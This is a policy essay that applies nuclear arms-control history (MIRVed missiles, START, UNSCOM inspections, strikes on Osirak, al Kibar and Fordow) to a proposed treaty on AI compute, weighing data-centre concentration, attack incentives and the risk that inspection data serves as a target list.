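The superpowers had a similar concentration problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they put several warheads on each land-based missile. The Soviet SS-18 carried ten. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, those two can destroy ten warheads when the silo holds an SS-18, but only one when it holds a single-warhead missile.

Suppose each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece. An attacker can fire 20 missiles, aim two warheads at each of the other side's silos, and destroy all 1,000 of its warheads while keeping 800 in reserve. If each side instead has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, the same attack would take 2,000 warheads, twice as many as the attacker has. If it fired all 1,000, it would have none left and its victim would still have 500. The total number of warheads is the same in both cases, but in the second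 case neither side gains by striking first.

Verification was partly responsible for the more dangerous arrangement, according to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Ronald Reagan appointed under Brent Scowcroft to decide the future of America's land-based missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers much more easily than warheads, and the Soviet Union typically opposed inspections on its territory. Negotiators therefore limited launchers, and both sides responded by building large missiles with many warheads. Large missiles were also cheaper per warhead, because they needed fewer guidance systems.

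AI developers have similar economic reasons to prefer large sites, and a treaty that limited the number of sites would give them another. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles* quotes the commission's warning that it would be "destabilizing in the extreme" to treat an SS-18 and a small single-warhead missile as equal because each was one missile. Counting Colossus 2 and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents as one data centre each would have the same flaw. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this flaw by having states register chips as well as locations, but Article V would not stop the largest sites from growing.

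The commission wanted to lower the value of each target, so it recommended that the United States spread its warheads over more launchers and design a single-warhead missile of about 15 tons for use in the early 1990s. It was also uneasy about having only a few large submarines at sea with around 200 warheads each, and proposed research on smaller ones. It warned, in a passage reprinted by the defence think tank NIPP (2024), against cutting warheads so fast that too few launchers would remain to survive an attack.

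Yet the commission also recommended putting 100 new MX missiles, each built to carry ten warheads, into existing silos it knew were vulnerable. It argued that cancelling the MX would weaken America's negotiating position and leave it unable to threaten hardened Soviet targets. It also thought the Soviet Union could not easily destroy the silos and the bomber bases at the same time. In the short term, these considerations outweighed the dangers of concentration, which the commission had explained convincingly. President Reagan endorsed the whole package (Reagan Library, 1983).

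Ten years later the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead and cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed warheads. It still allowed multiple warheads on submarine missiles, up to 1,750 warheads per side, because submarines at sea are much harder to find than silos. General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that missiles with many warheads had given both sides a greater incentive to shoot first in a crisis.

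The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) gives rough survival rates for a surprise attack of 10 percent for warheads in silos, 30 percent for those on bombers, 65 percent for those on submarines, and 80 to 100 percent for those on mobile launchers that had already scattered. On these figures, the surviving share of American warheads would have risen from 37 percent before the first START treaty of 1991 to 40 percent under that treaty and 44 percent, or 1,520 warheads, under START II. But START II never took effect. Russia abandoned it on 14 June 2002, a day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol At a Glance* (2003).

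### Ten attacks on a varying number of sites

The same arithmetic applies to data centres. Suppose an attacker can make ten attacks, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and spreads them as evenly as possible over sites of equal size. If there are five sites, each faces two attacks and has a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving both, so on average 4 percent of the compute survives. If there are 50 sites, the attacker can target only ten and destroys eight on average, so 84 percent of the compute survives.

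For comparison, the last column of the table shows the result for inspectors, using the formula for random visits. It assumes that one site is cheating and that inspectors have time to visit ten sites, or all of them if there are fewer than ten.

| Number of sites | Expected share of compute that survives | Chance that at least one site survives | Chance that inspectors visit the cheating site |
|---|---|---|---|
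| 1 | Near 0% | Near 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 4% | 18% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 84% | 100% | 20% |
| 200 | 96% | 100% | 5% |

Above ten sites, concentration helps inspectors and attackers almost equally. The inspectors' chance is 10/N and the expected loss is 8/N, so halving the number of sites doubles both. At ten sites, the inspectors' chance reaches 100 percent, so going from ten sites to five would not improve it. But the share of its compute that the state could expect to keep would fall from 20 percent to 4 percent. The state would save on permanent inspection teams, but five teams cost little compared with the chips.

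Repeated inspections make a larger number of sites easier to verify. If inspectors visited ten of 50 sites at random every month, they would have a 93 percent chance over a year of visiting a site that cheated throughout, though a much lower chance of catching a short forbidden run. An attacker gains less from repeated strikes, because after the first wave the victim can strengthen its defences, move work elsewhere and retaliate.

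Schelling found that the number of missiles an attacker needs grows faster than the number of targets. He imagined a defender that needed 100 of its missiles to survive and an attacker whose missiles each had an even chance of destroying one. The attacker would need just over 200 missiles to defeat a force of 200, more than 800 to defeat a force of 400, and more than 2,400 to defeat a force of 800. He concluded that a treaty allowing more missiles could be safer than one allowing fewer. By analogy, a state that needed a fixed amount of its AI compute to survive would be safer if it had well over that amount, spread over many sites.

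The table is simplified. Real sites differ in size, and an attacker would start with the largest. Two attacks on each of today's five largest sites would destroy about a tenth of the world's AI compute, because those sites hold only 10 to 13 percent of it. The attacks may also succeed or fail together, for example if one air-defence system covers several sites or several depend on the same part of the electricity grid. The 80 percent chance that each attack succeeds is only an assumption. If the chance were 50 percent, a state with five sites could expect to keep 25 percent of its compute and a state with ten could expect to keep half.

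As before, a state's compute is worth 100, and a needless war is a loss of 70. In a surprise attack, the state would lose 96 if it had five sites and 16 if it had 50. If striking first would prevent that entire loss, the preemption threshold would be 42 percent with five sites and 81 percent with 50. Gathering compute into five sites would therefore make preemption far more tempting, but only if striking first saved the compute, which it usually would not.

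### Whether losing data centres disarms a state

A state that destroys its rival's missiles protects its own, but destroying the rival's data centres does not protect the attacker's data centres. The rival would still have its missiles, aircraft and drones, and a new reason to use them against those data centres. For compute, *a* is therefore about zero or negative, and the threshold is at or above 100 percent. Two states with vulnerable data centres and secure armed forces have little reason to preempt.

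The balance between nuclear powers would therefore survive the loss of a great deal of compute. The 1,520 American warheads that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected to survive an attack were on submarines and bombers and in silos. A country with a force like that could lose all its large data centres and still retaliate.

The comparison with missiles becomes closer if armed forces depend on AI that runs at a few sites, which they might use to choose targets, coordinate air defences or protect their networks. Even then, a few GPUs can run a trained model, so a careful military could keep copies at its own bases, much as it keeps spare command posts. It would still be vulnerable if it needed a very large amount of inference at once, for instance to run many thousands of AI agents repairing and defending its networks. An attack on the data centres running those agents could then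 make other attacks easier, which would give a large advantage to whoever struck first.

AI could also threaten the forces that a state relies on for retaliation. In 1983 the President's Commission on Strategic Forces expected missile submarines to remain hard to find for a long time, but it still wanted other forces as insurance against a breakthrough in detection. A state might believe that its rival was training an AI system that could find submarines or stop most incoming missiles. Its motive for attacking the training site would be preventive at first, but would become harder to distinguish from preemption as the system neared completion, because the state would expect to be disarmed soon afterwards. Powell treats prevention and preemption as versions of the same problem because a large first-strike advantage is itself a rapid shift in power towards whoever moves first.

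An owner who fears an attack on a data centre can copy its models to another site. At 10 gigabits per second, sending a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes. Copying the models threatens nobody, whereas the commander of an exposed airfield may send his bombers off early, which alarms the other side.

An owner with worse intentions could start a forbidden training run before the site was lost. A very large site could exceed the draft treaty's limit in minutes, although a more useful run would take longer. Starting such a run is the nearest equivalent to sending the bombers off early, and it would give the rival a new reason to attack. The danger is greater at a concentrated site because its chips already have the fast links that a large run needs.

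### Attacks in a war already under way

Two states already at war don't have to worry about starting a needless one, so attacking a data centre makes sense to them if the damage would outweigh the price of the weapons and the harm from any escalation. At the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, the chips now at Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100-equivalents) would cost around $46 billion, although newer chips cost less for the same capacity. Even a modest chance of destroying them could justify using an expensive missile.

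Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare data centres to airfields, which keep a country's air power in fixed places that an enemy can find. In their model, each country builds up its AI capability by investing in chips, electricity, water and skilled staff. If two countries begin an arms race, each gains an incentive to reduce the other's supply of these inputs as well as increase its own. An enemy would look for whichever input was scarcest. A country with plenty of chips but little spare electricity could lose more from an attack on a substation than from one on a server hall.

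The model is a set of cause-and-effect diagrams without numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how strong the incentive is or how it compares with the fear of retaliation. The paper's main evidence that governments already think this way is Iran's attack on Amazon's facilities in March 2026. The attack shows that a government at war may choose to hit data centres, but one campaign in one region is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would attack the other's home territory, where the risk of escalation would be far greater.

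The comparison with airfields is also imperfect. Aircraft already in the air when their base is destroyed can land elsewhere. A data centre's chips cannot be moved in the same way, but much of its work can shift to other sites if they have spare capacity. The more concentrated the compute, the more spare capacity those sites need. If one of 50 equal sites goes down, the others need about 2 percent more capacity to take over its work, compared with 25 percent if one of five goes down.

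An enemy might prefer to threaten a site without destroying it. Schelling compared the nuclear balance to an old exchange of hostages, in which each side kept its promises because the other could harm people it cared about. A hostage is useful only while alive, and an enemy that destroys a country's only large data centre has no others to threaten. If the country had five, the enemy could destroy one and demand concessions for sparing the other four. A handful of sites may therefore be better suited to coercion than a single site, which invites an attack meant to do damage. With 200 sites, losing any one would hurt too little for the threat to have much effect.

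Proof from inspections that the chips are doing permitted work will not deter an enemy that wants to damage a country's economy or armed forces. The enemy may even prefer to strike a site whose permitted work includes running the country's banks or planning its military supplies.

### What a strike destroys and what survives

An attacker can destroy chips, buildings, and power and cooling equipment. The owner then loses the income from the site and has to train its models elsewhere. Colossus 2 took about sixteen months to go from the start of land clearing to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so rebuilding a site of that size could take more than a year, even for an owner that already had the money and permits.

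Replacing the chips might be quicker. If the world has 45 million H100-equivalents and the stock is still tripling each year, manufacturers need only about eleven days to add the 1,475,000 that Colossus 2 now contains. The owner would have to outbid other customers and find electricity, but the loss would not be permanent. It could last much longer under a treaty that limits new chip production, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow. If the limits prevented a state from replacing its lost chips, the same attack would be worth more to its rival. Negotiators could address this by promising in advance that the victim of an attack could replace its chips.

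Trained models are much harder to destroy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also make many copies during training, because they run the model on many chips at once and save it at intervals. Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove that every copy is gone, even when the owner has deleted them all. An attacker who bombs one building doesn't have the owner's cooperation and can be far less certain that no copies survive.

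The damage from an attack therefore depends heavily on its timing. Suppose a training run needs 90 days at a large site, and an enemy destroys the site on day 60. The owner has another site a fifth as large. If it saved a recent copy of the partly trained model elsewhere, it can finish the remaining 30 days of work in 150 days, a delay of 120 days. If it kept no copy, it has to start again, which takes 450 days, a delay of 420 days. If the attack comes after the run has finished, the model survives and the owner loses only the capacity to run it on a large scale and to train the next one. A government that wanted to prevent the model from being completed would want to attack before the run finished, when it would also know least about what the model could do.

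The same is partly true of uranium. A state whose enrichment plant is bombed keeps any enriched uranium it has stored elsewhere, and may need only a small hidden plant to finish enriching it. But uranium cannot be copied the way an AI developer can copy its model to every country where it has an office. The state has a fixed quantity of it, so inspectors can account for it and an enemy can try to seize or bury it.

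Spreading copies of a model widely both helps and hinders an agreement. A state that does so has less to lose from an attack, and so less reason to fear one. But its rivals would find it harder to confirm that it had locked away or deleted a dangerous model, and destroying a data centre would not confirm this either.

Skilled people would usually survive too, since researchers can work far from the chips they use. Barnett notes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the most capable models. Those people would still know how to design the next training run, but they would have fewer chips to test their ideas on.

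AI systems that can do research would make a strike even less effective. Barnett points out that such models could speed up the search for better training methods without any new large training run. An owner with copies of one and enough small clusters to run them could keep reducing the compute needed for its next model while it rebuilt. Destroying every large site might then gain the attacker much less time than the rebuilding took.

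## When inspection data can serve as a target list

An attacker has to know what to hit, and inspections may reveal those targets. A state that would otherwise be willing to prove its compliance may therefore refuse inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it has blocked many arms control agreements. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but that monitoring may also help the other side win a war.

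### A model of monitoring and attack

Coe and Vaynman's model has an inspecting state and an inspected state. In each round, the inspecting state either offers a way to divide what they are disputing or starts a costly conflict, such as a bombing campaign, an invasion or an arms race. The inspected state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It may then secretly try to arm, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the inspecting state notices it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present.

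Cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two states save by avoiding conflict, which the inspecting state can use to reward compliance. *G* is how much better the inspected state would do once armed than if its rival caught and punished it, and δ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the expected loss, because the reward stops if the attempt succeeds or if it fails and inspectors discover it.

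Suppose the dispute is worth 10 a round and each round counts for 90 percent of the one before, so the whole dispute is worth 100. Without an agreement, the inspecting state would attack. It could expect 55 from the war, its rival could expect 15, and the war would destroy the other 30. If the rival armed first, it could expect 80. Each attempt to arm lowers the rival's payoff by 2 and has a 20 percent chance of success. The rival would therefore gain 0.9 × 0.2 × (80 − 15) − 2 = 9.7 by cheating, and a 20 percent chance of detection in each round is just enough to deter it.

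Inspectors may also learn things that would help in an attack. If this raises the inspecting state's return from war to 70 and lowers its rival's to 10, the two have less to gain from an agreement, and the chance of detection needed to sustain one rises to 49 percent. If the inspecting state's return rises to 80, no agreement works, however good the detection. This round's settlement is worth 10 to the two states together. In the next round, the inspecting state could attack, which is worth 72 today, while its rival could expel the inspectors and try to arm, which is worth about 23. An agreement would have to provide at least the total of these, 105, but there is only 100 to share.

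Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing useful, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, even if the inspected state could arm very quickly. This result depends on their assumption that rounds are short, so little arming happens before the other side can react. If arming always succeeded within one round, a cheater in the example would gain 56.5 and lose at most 27, so even perfect inspection would not deter cheating. Colossus 2 could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about 11 minutes. The result therefore applies to AI chips only if states can react to a violation very fast, or if a militarily decisive training run takes much longer than one that merely exceeds the limit.

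The trade-off in the model includes only how inspections change the outcome of a war. It leaves out the separate risk that moving chips into fewer sites could raise the return from an attack before any inspector arrived.

The trade-off gets worse when a capability is small, quick to produce or spread over many places, because inspectors then have to look harder. It also gets worse when a site holds unrelated secrets. Concentrating compute reduces the number of places to inspect, but it may put more secrets in each one.

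Inspections can also reveal secrets that are not about targets. Between the world wars, British ministers opposed inspections of their land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons Britain had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The same governments did agree to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count in the shipyards.

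### Civilian and military uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies to see how civilian uses affect arms control. It compares how easily an observer could tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and a closer look reveals more about other things when the technology is widely used.

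| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Widely used | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range ballistic missiles | Yes | No | Limits, with few problems over information |
| Production of nuclear material | No | No | Limits with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits that states checked with their own intelligence |
| Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | No | Yes | Nothing |

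On this account, nuclear inspections were acceptable because a nuclear plant has little to do with the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors picked by the Soviets would steal industrial secrets, but they did not raise wider military risks. They also thought inspections would reassure the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give the Soviets less reason to attack.

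A ban on anti-satellite weapons would have required close inspection of spacecraft, because one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. But satellites guided weapons, tracked enemy forces and carried commercial traffic, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about them.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same "dead zone". Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their software, and AI will have uses throughout the armed forces and the economy. They suggest that states might do better to regulate how other states use AI than to limit what AI those states possess.

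Their argument is more convincing for limits on military AI than for limits on very large training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would normally ban training runs above a fixed size, so inspectors would need to know what a model was for only if its developer wanted an exemption. The treaty's technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and inspectors would then have to check that the model was really for that use. Coe and Vaynman mention a similarly broad option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have removed the problem of telling military vehicles from civilian ones, but it would have badly damaged the civilian economy. A ban on large training runs would also do harm, by ruling out civilian models that many people want.

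Such a ban would not solve the problem that a large data centre may serve banks, hospitals, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies at once. Article V of the draft treaty could make this worse by requiring owners of small clusters to move them into larger shared facilities. An inspector who visited one building might then learn something about dozens of organisations.

### UN inspectors in Iraq

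After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme, parts of which Iraq had hidden before the war. More than 7,000 inspectors served with UNSCOM over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999).

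At first Iraq had weapons to hide, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Later investigations found that it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam's fear of a coup, which the United States was trying to bring about. The Special Security Organization both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places connected with its security.

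The US government confirmed some of the spying. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial scanners that picked up the coded radio traffic of Saddam's security forces, and couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation, which was meant to find out how Iraq was hiding its weapons. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported that American officials admitted the United States had received other intelligence as a by-product, but denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam.

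A more serious allegation, still unconfirmed, is that American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's chairman. From March 1996, these stations radioed pictures to Baghdad from UNSCOM's cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. The allegation comes from Gellman (1999), who cited documents and unnamed US government employees. Rolf Ekeus, who chaired UNSCOM when the system was built, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the White House and the State Department refused to comment directly.

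According to *Desert Fox Delivery* (Arkin 1999), the folders UNSCOM had prepared for inspecting particular buildings in Iraq became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them in Operation Desert Fox. Arkin obtained the target list and spoke to nearly a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. The United States and Britain ordered the attack on 13 December 1998, expecting UNSCOM to report that Iraq was not cooperating. UNSCOM did so two days later, and the bombing began on 16 December and lasted four days.

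Of the 100 targets, 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of Saddam's guards. Another 35 were air defences, and only 13 were related to chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The target list is good evidence of what the planners wanted to hit, but Arkin's claim about the folders depends on his own reporting. Several American newspapers reported during the bombing that planners had drawn on UNSCOM's work, which fits his claim. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet, collected some of these reports.

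The inspectors' knowledge was most useful for targeting places they had studied closely. UNSCOM's cameras watched all the suspected missile plants on the target list, and its inspectors had recorded which equipment Iraq could not replace. Yet after seven years of inspections, the planners still could not identify chemical or biological weapons production sites with the certainty their commander demanded. Full cooperation would therefore have made Iraq's declared plants and its leaders easier to strike, but hidden production might still have escaped attack.

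This doesn't show that inspections caused the bombing, because Washington had already decided to punish Iraq for obstructing them. The information from inspections mainly affected which buildings it hit. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That is hard to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist permanent inspections. The case is better evidence that a government may refuse inspections for fear of attack even when it has no forbidden weapons.

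It also shows the limits of using an international body. A neutral inspectorate could in theory report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else confidential, but UNSCOM borrowed staff and equipment from governments with their own interests in Iraq, chiefly the United States.

### Counting missiles without locating them

The superpowers sometimes wanted to prove how many missiles they had without letting the other side destroy them all. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, with 23 shelters for each missile. Heavy vehicles would have carried either the missile or a dummy of similar weight between shelters, so that an observer could not tell which shelter held the missile.

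The Soviet Union also needed to know that the United States had not put extra missiles in the empty shelters. The plan therefore included roof panels that crews could open so that Soviet satellites could photograph the inside. If the crews opened all 23 shelters in a group, the photographs would show one missile. The crews could then close the roofs and move the missile again.

The Soviet Union would have known the exact position of every shelter, but it would have needed at least 4,600 warheads to attack all 200 missiles. If it attacked 1,000 shelters, it could expect to destroy about 43 missiles. But if a spy learned which shelters were occupied, 200 warheads might be enough. The scheme therefore depended on keeping the occupied shelters secret between inspections. Many people in Nevada and Utah opposed it, and President Reagan cancelled it in 1981.

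START I, the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, dealt with missiles that were already mobile. The Soviet Union carried some of its long-range missiles on large trucks. In normal times it had to base the trucks in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. The United States could visit the bases, and could also ask the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at some of them and show the launchers to American satellites.

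The trucks could leave for a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres per base, nearly the size of England, and in a crisis they could disperse even further. The other side could check the number of launchers at their bases but lost track of them when an attack was most likely. Dispersed missiles were therefore much more likely to survive a surprise attack than missiles in silos.

Scher and colleagues cite START I's confidential agreement on exchanging coordinates and diagrams of fixed sites as a precedent for their own register of AI chips. Sharing a missile silo's exact coordinates revealed little, since the silo could not move and satellites had probably photographed it already. Mobile missiles were protected mainly by being hard to find, and continuously sharing their exact locations would have removed that protection.

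### What a declaration would add for AI compute

The largest data centres cannot move, so they are more like missile silos than mobile missiles. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably know where these data centres are, so registering them would tell an attacker little about their location.

Outsiders often have to guess which chips a building holds, which is why Epoch AI had to cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site so sharply. An accurate register would show which chips each site holds, and an attacker could use it to pick the sites whose loss would most harm training.

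Inspectors inside the building could learn which halls run military work, which transformers have spares and which cooling pumps serve several halls. Suppose an enemy would normally need ten missiles to disable a site, but only two if it knew which equipment the whole site depended on. Ten missiles could then disable five sites instead of one. The real advantage might be much smaller, because most data centres have backup systems and satellites can already photograph outdoor substations, but UNSCOM's list of irreplaceable equipment is a reason not to assume it would be zero.

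A declaration reveals most about small sites, which rivals also most want declared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and think a state could probably hide one. Twenty such clusters could together do a training run that needed 100,000 chips, if developers learned to train efficiently over long distances. An honest state might want these clusters as a reserve that an enemy could not find, but a rival might suspect they were for cheating. Once declared, they could no longer serve either purpose in secret.

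Scher and Thiergart also cite secrecy as a reason to track AI chips instead of data centres. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI, and some data centres run classified government networks. A full list of data centres would reveal to an enemy many sites unrelated to the agreement. Tracking chips would avoid that, although a government that kept AI chips in a classified facility would still have to declare those chips.

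Article V also permits little of the secrecy that START I allowed. Its rules on registering and moving chips would keep other states informed of where every large cluster was. In an emergency, such as a feared attack, a state could move its chips first, but it would have to report the new location as soon as practicable. Chips are also much harder to move than missiles on trucks, because they need power and cooling wherever they go. It would be easier to move the work between sites and keep secret which site was running the most important jobs. Inspectors might be able to confirm that all the work was permitted without revealing where each job ran.

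One could cite the United States as evidence that the trade-off is mild for compute. Private companies own most of its large data centres, and reporters, permit offices and satellite companies already publish much about them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest where civilian firms own the sites and a free press has already revealed much of what inspectors would see. The United States would give up few secrets by declaring sites such as Colossus 2, and it might gain a rival's confidence, as West Germany hoped to.

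China would probably lose more than the United States from the same register, because outsiders know less about its data centres and its government publishes less about how the armed forces use them. The Soviet Union likewise thought it had more to lose from inspections during the Cold War. A rule that treats both sides identically may therefore still look unfair to one of them.

A greater worry is that inspectors' equipment could help an attacker. The draft treaty needs continuous monitoring because breakout could be fast, and some proposals would put a sensor or network tap on every chip. If a hostile agency could tamper with those devices, it might learn what the chips were doing or find a way to disable them without bombing the facility. Gellman's story about the hidden antennas may be wrong, but a government that remembers it will want to take every device apart before allowing it into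 a data centre.

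## Strikes on nuclear facilities, and sites that were spared

No state is publicly known to have bombed a data centre to stop a training run, but past strikes on nuclear sites to prevent weapons development offer some evidence on whether concentrating a capability in a few places invites attack. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

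The earliest target was a single plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, which the Allies thought Germany's bomb project could not do without. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months. Germany then tried to ship the heavy water and equipment home, and saboteurs sank the ferry. The Allies attacked the plant repeatedly because it was so important, but they were already at war with Germany, so the attacks did not risk starting a new war. Peacetime attacks are therefore better evidence about the risks of a compute agreement.

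### Osirak, 1980 and 1981

In 1981 Iraq's nuclear programme centred on Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq hoped to use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iran had attacked the reactor a few days after Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, but did only minor damage. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it in less than two minutes, before it had started running. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them against Israel.

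Outsiders knew the Osiraq site well. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, French technicians worked there all the time and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb in secret, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would also have needed extra fuel, which France supplied and could cut off.

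Governments disagreed about how dangerous the reactor was. The CIA estimated that it could make 1 kg of plutonium a year, Iraq 2 kg, France 4 kg and Israel 8 kg. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so Israel's estimate implied more than one bomb's worth a year and the CIA's implied one every five years. Inspectors could not settle the disagreement, because it concerned what Iraq might do later with a reactor that was not yet running.

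Inspections also depended on the host country letting inspectors in, a weakness that mattered again in Iran. After the Iranian raid of 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months, saying the building was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed, and the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

Historians disagree about what the Israeli raid achieved. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used several new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid started a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Reiter dates the weapons effort earlier, to an order Saddam gave his scientists in December 1979, and thinks the raid enlarged it. By his figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.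 Some of his evidence comes from the memoirs of Iraqi scientists, and other insiders accuse one of those scientists, Khidhir Hamza, of making things up.

Defenders of the Osirak raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Reiter replies that France would have cut off the fuel if Iraq had diverted plutonium, and that Iraqi engineers had not solved bomb design by 1991 anyway. His argument depends on France's resolve, which nobody tested. He and Braut-Hegghammer agree that the programme became secret after the raid. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors confirm that Osirak was a ruin, while it built new plants elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise them.

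### Iraq in 1991

American planners began the 1991 Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty. Before the war, the inspectors had seen only what Iraq declared, so neither they nor the planners knew how far the programme had spread.

The United States went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the nuclear sites were an additional target. Brent Scowcroft, by then the national security adviser, thought Saddam's unpredictability made an Iraqi bomb especially dangerous. According to Fuhrmann, the bombing heavily damaged some nuclear plants, but many bombs missed. Other plants escaped, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

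The ceasefire then forced Iraq to admit inspectors on terms that no undefeated state has accepted. The inspectors uncovered far more of the programme than the bombers had hit. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, an enrichment plant that the war had left largely intact, to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. Of all the attacks described here, only the 1991 bombing led to better verification, which also depended on Iraq losing the war.

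### Syria in 2007

Syria was building a single reactor, at al Kibar in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. It had not declared the reactor, so inspectors did not know about it. Israel found out and asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush believed his air force could destroy the reactor easily, but he refused because attacking a country without warning would cause a severe backlash. Israel bombed the site itself in September 2007, before the reactor was running. Syria bulldozed the remains. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and the IAEA concluded three years later that the building had very likely been a reactor.

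Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned Israel for this attack on Syria, whereas many had condemned the bombing of Osirak, which was under IAEA safeguards. Secrecy did not protect Syria once Israel knew the location, and it may have reduced foreign sympathy for Syria. A state that hid a large AI cluster would run the same risk.

### Natanz and Fordow

Unlike Iraq and Syria, Iran spread out and buried its nuclear programme. The plant at Natanz, which an opposition group exposed in 2002, had its main halls underground. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another plant, at Fordow near Qom, which Iran was building inside a mountain under perhaps 80 metres of rock. Iran had told the IAEA about Fordow only four days earlier.

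Fordow's size made it suspicious. Turning natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. If Iran had filled it with its oldest centrifuges, each of which provides a little under one unit a year, the plant could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in about two years. Enriching one year's fuel for a large power reactor would have taken roughly forty years.

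Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, maintains that Iran put its sites underground to protect them, not to hide them, according to JNS's *Iran*. For Fordow, both motives are plausible. But the motive hardly mattered to a rival, because a plant that could survive a raid could also finish producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb during the raid.

The 2015 nuclear agreement stopped enrichment at Fordow. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment there in 2019. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. By 13 June 2025 it had 440.9 kg at that level. According to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, this would be enough for ten weapons by an IAEA yardstick if Iran enriched it further.

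Such uranium is already most of the way to weapons grade. Enriching enough of it for one bomb takes about 60 more separative work units, a little over 1 percent of the total enrichment work. If each of Iran's newer centrifuges performs about five units a year, 150 of them could do this in a month.

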